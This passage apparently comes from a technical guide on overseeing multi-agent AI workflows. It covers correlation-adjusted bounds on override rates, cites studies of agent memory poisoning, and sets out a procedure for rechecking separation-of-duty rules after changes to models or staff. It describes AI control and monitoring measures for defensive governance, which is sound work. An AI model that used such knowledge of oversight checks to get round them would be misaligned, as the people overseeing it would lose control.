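
| Correlation between runs in the same week | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
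| 0.1 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

Even a weak correlation more than doubles the bound. The team can't estimate the correlation from a record with no overrides, but it can check whether past absences and blocked runs fell in the same weeks.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrected its own result for this reason. An earlier draft gave an upper bound of 2.65% on the rate of an event that had occurred in none of 141 trials. But the trials came from only a few configurations, so the bound rises to 8.8% with a correlation of 0.1 and 41.7% with a correlation of 1. The 2,304 clean trials in *Deny Without Disabling* also came from only 32 scenarios. If all the trials in a scenario always had the same result, the bound would be about 9%, compared with 0.13% if the trials were independent.

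All of these bounds apply only to recorded overrides, under the conditions in which the team collected the record.

### Checking again when something changes

A change to a rule, a model or the staff can create new obstacles without making the workflow impossible to complete. The table's baseline is R1 to R4 with c1, and it assumes that each principal is independently absent for 5% of runs.

| Change | Valid plans | Runs blocked |
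| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 1.6% |
| b1 moves to model A | 18 | 5.9% |
| The team restores R5 | 8 | 10.2% |
| h1 leaves | 6 | 14.5% |

Each change passes the satisfiability check, but h1's departure alone increases the share of blocked runs from about one in sixty to one in seven. A combination of changes can also fail the check even if each one passes separately. For example, if the team restores R5 and moves b1 to model A, c1 is the only agent left outside model A, but R4 and R5 require two. Moving b1 changes no rule or authorization list, so a team that repeats the check only when its policy documents change would miss this conflict.

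The following procedure covers all three kinds of change.

1. **Keep one current description of the workflow.** It should include the rules and their owners, the authorization lists, and each agent's model and developer. One person should be responsible for it, with a deputy.
2. **Check planned changes before they take effect.** Apply them to a copy of the description and run the satisfiability check, with all optional steps included. If several changes are pending, check them together in the order in which they will take effect.
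3. **If no valid plan remains, find the conflict.** Send the minimal conflicting set to the owners of those rules and hold the change until they agree on a repair. If the change has already happened, for example because a provider withdrew a model, pause new runs and use overrides only for work that can't wait.
4. **If a valid plan remains, test absences.** Remove each principal in turn, then each group that could be absent together. Recalculate the expected share of blocked runs.
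5. **Compare the old and new plans.** Look for combinations that used to be impossible, such as one person writing and approving the same change.
6. **Check runs already in progress.** Keep their completed steps fixed and confirm that each run can still finish.
7. **Decide which evidence is out of date.** Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes recording the configuration, expiry date and dependencies of each piece of evidence, so that a change invalidates only what depends on it. The proposal is untested, but the principle is sensible. If b1 gets a new model, the team should repeat b1's tests with planted defects and start a new count of clean runs for the rules that involve b1. It can keep its results for h2.
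8. **Repeat the check every month, even if nobody has reported a change.** Compare the description with the accounts, permissions and model versions actually in use, and run the check on what is really there.
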